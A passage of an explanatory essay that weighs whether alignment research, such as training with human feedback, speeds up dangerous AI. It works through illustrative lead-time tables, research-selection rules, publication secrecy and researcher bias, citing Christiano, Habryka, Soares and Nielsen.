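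To see when this defence works, suppose that each year of lead over the next inventor produces safety benefits equal to 2% of the danger. Once companies use the method in products, each further year of lead also brings dangerous AI forward by half a month, which does harm equal to 4% of the danger. The table shows the net benefit as a percentage of the danger. All the inputs are invented except v, which is again 8%.

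| Years until someone else would have invented it | Companies use it immediately | Companies use it after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | −6 | +6 |
| 4 | −8 | +4 |
| 6 | −12 | 0 |
| 8 | −16 | −4 |

If companies use the method immediately, a shorter lead over other inventors makes the project less harmful but never beneficial. If companies start using it after three years, the project does good as long as someone else would have invented the method within six years. The argument that somebody else would have done it can therefore justify a project only if the safety benefits start before the commercial ones. Christiano makes this claim too, saying that his team did the work before it was a big deal commercially and that others would have done it by the time it mattered.

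The evidence is mixed on whether anyone would have developed training with human feedback without alignment research. Christiano thinks John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka replies that Schulman was also motivated by safety, so his case doesn't show that people who cared only about capabilities would have developed it.

Habryka also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly after its release in February 2023. He guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and concluded that the alternatives to human feedback were not good enough for a commercial product. Another commenter blamed poor training, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that Google's LaMDA, which was trained without human feedback, did not.

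### Rules for choosing research

A researcher who wants to avoid speeding up AI could refuse any project that might improve capabilities. This would rule out much of the work that companies are likely to use, and someone else might do that work anyway. Even Soares accepts some risk of capability gains from theoretical work, because he thinks major progress on alignment is humanity's main hope. Refusing makes most sense for projects with vague safety benefits and obvious commercial ones.

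Comparing the ratio of safety to capability is more flexible, but it can give the wrong answer because it leaves out the value of time. Suppose that project A removes 4% of the danger and loses a quarter of a month, while project B removes 12% and loses a month. A has the better ratio, 16 to 12. But if a month is worth an 8% reduction in danger, B is better, with a net benefit of 4% to A's 2%. If a month is worth 20%, both do net harm.

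Funders face the same problem. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models a fund for alignment research in which some of the money ends up advancing capabilities. In the model, if that share exceeds a critical level, spending more does more harm than good. Kapelko would measure the share using the correlations between safety and capability tests that Ren and colleagues studied, but those correlations are calculated across finished models rather than individual projects.

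Researchers could also do the work without publishing it. Soares recommends caution about publishing both mainstream work and unusual ideas. He thinks unusual ideas are less likely to speed up AI but could speed it up more if they do. However, other companies cannot adopt a safety method they don't know about, and outsiders cannot check whether it works. Secrecy also does little to slow down a company that uses its own unpublished methods. Withholding results makes most sense when researchers can publish the safety finding without the part that improves capabilities.

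Ignoring the effect is reasonable for most projects. Christiano argues that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to advance capabilities, so their accidental contribution should be small. But by-products vary enormously in value, and the average is a poor guide to the value of a method that companies are eager to use. For projects developing such methods, it is worth at least roughly estimating M. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether malicious or irresponsible people could misuse its methods. Papers could assess capability gains in the same way.

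### Judging one's own work

These estimates are so uncertain that researchers can easily reach the answer they want. It would be suspicious if the alignment work that companies pay most for were also the work that most reduced the danger. Nielsen warns that companies tend to hire people whose beliefs suit the market, and that these researchers may mistake those beliefs for the truth.

Critics of practical alignment work have similar reasons to be careful. Soares makes an exception for theoretical research on the foundations of intelligent agents, which was long MIRI's speciality. Nielsen, who works outside AI companies, thinks people should usually work on strengthening institutions outside them. Either could be right, but each has recommended something close to what he or his colleagues already do.

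One way to reduce the bias is to ask someone outside a project to estimate G and M before it starts, and to decide in advance how large M would have to be to stop the project. Christiano deserves credit for publishing an estimate of M for his own work, but he added it in a footnote long after he wrote his defence, when ChatGPT was already out.
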